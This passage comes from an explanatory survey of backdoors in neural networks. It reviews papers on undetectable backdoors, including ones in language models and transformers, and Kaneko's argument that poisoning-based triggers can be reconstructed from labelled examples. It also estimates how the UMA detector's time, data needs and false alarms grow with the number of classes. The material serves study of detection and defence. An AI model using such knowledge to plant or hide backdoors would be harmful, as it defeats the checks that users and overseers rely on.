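Later papers have tried to extend the results to more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers neural networks more generally, but assumes that a very strong method of scrambling programs exists and that honest suppliers scramble their networks too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers such constructions far from practical. It studies backdoors in deep networks that are statistically undetectable, meaning that extra computing power doesn't help to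 detect them.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) targets pre-trained classifiers with several layers. According to the paper, clean weights in the single-layer setting come from a known random distribution, which provides a clear standard for what a clean network looks like. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern convolutional networks and transformers. The gap between the 2022 theorem and the networks people download is therefore narrowing.

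Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach the network which inputs are triggers only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule for recognising triggers, so a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

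Kaneko tested the argument on four language models. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was hard to learn, both accuracies stayed near 50%.

The proof doesn't depend on the type of network, so it applies to image classifiers as well. But it is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists, and it requires labelled examples of triggers, which a defender with only a network and some clean images doesn't have. The result makes it unlikely that ordinary poisoning can use cryptography to hide a trigger rule, but it doesn't give that defender a way to find one.

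### Access, images and time

UMA is demanding to use even against backdoors it can detect. For example, it needs the network's weights, which some other detectors don't. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.93 on TrojAI networks using only the networks' outputs. Its method does without the weights partly by assuming more about the trigger, since it looks for only two kinds, single-colour polygons and five known image filters. It tries every filter on every pair of source and target classes, which means 450 combinations for ten classes and almost five million for 1,000, although the networks it was built for had at most 25 classes.

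UMA also needs clean images of every class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. At that rate, a dataset with 1,000 classes would have a million images, and a defender who had that many might prefer to train their own classifier. A defender testing a face-recognition network may not have pictures of everyone it recognises.

The cost in time grows with the number of classes too, but how fast depends on the images. Most of UMA's 195 seconds on a ten-class network probably went on unlearning, which takes separate passes through the images for each class. If the total number of images stays the same, the time grows in proportion to the number of classes. If the number of images per class stays the same, every pass also gets longer, and the time grows with the square of the number of classes:

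| Classes | UMA, same total number of images | UMA, same number per class | Source–target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 90 |
| 100 | 33 minutes | 5.4 hours | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 hours | 23 days | 999,000 |

These estimates assume the same hardware, image size and network. Real 1,000-class networks are usually larger and take larger images, so the times would be longer. With 1,000 classes, the faster option leaves only ten images per class, which may be too few for clean unlearning and almost certainly too few to train the second network. The last column counts the searches needed to detect source-specific backdoors. UMA doesn't attempt these searches.

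More classes also mean more chances of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent across the ten classes of a CIFAR-10 network, UMA's 6.4% false positive rate would correspond to about 0.7% per class. At that rate per class, UMA would flag 99.9% of clean networks with 1,000 classes. The real figure may be far lower, since UMA raised fewer false alarms with 43 classes than with ten. But without tests on networks that large, a defender with an ImageNet classifier would have to guess both the false positive rate and the right threshold.
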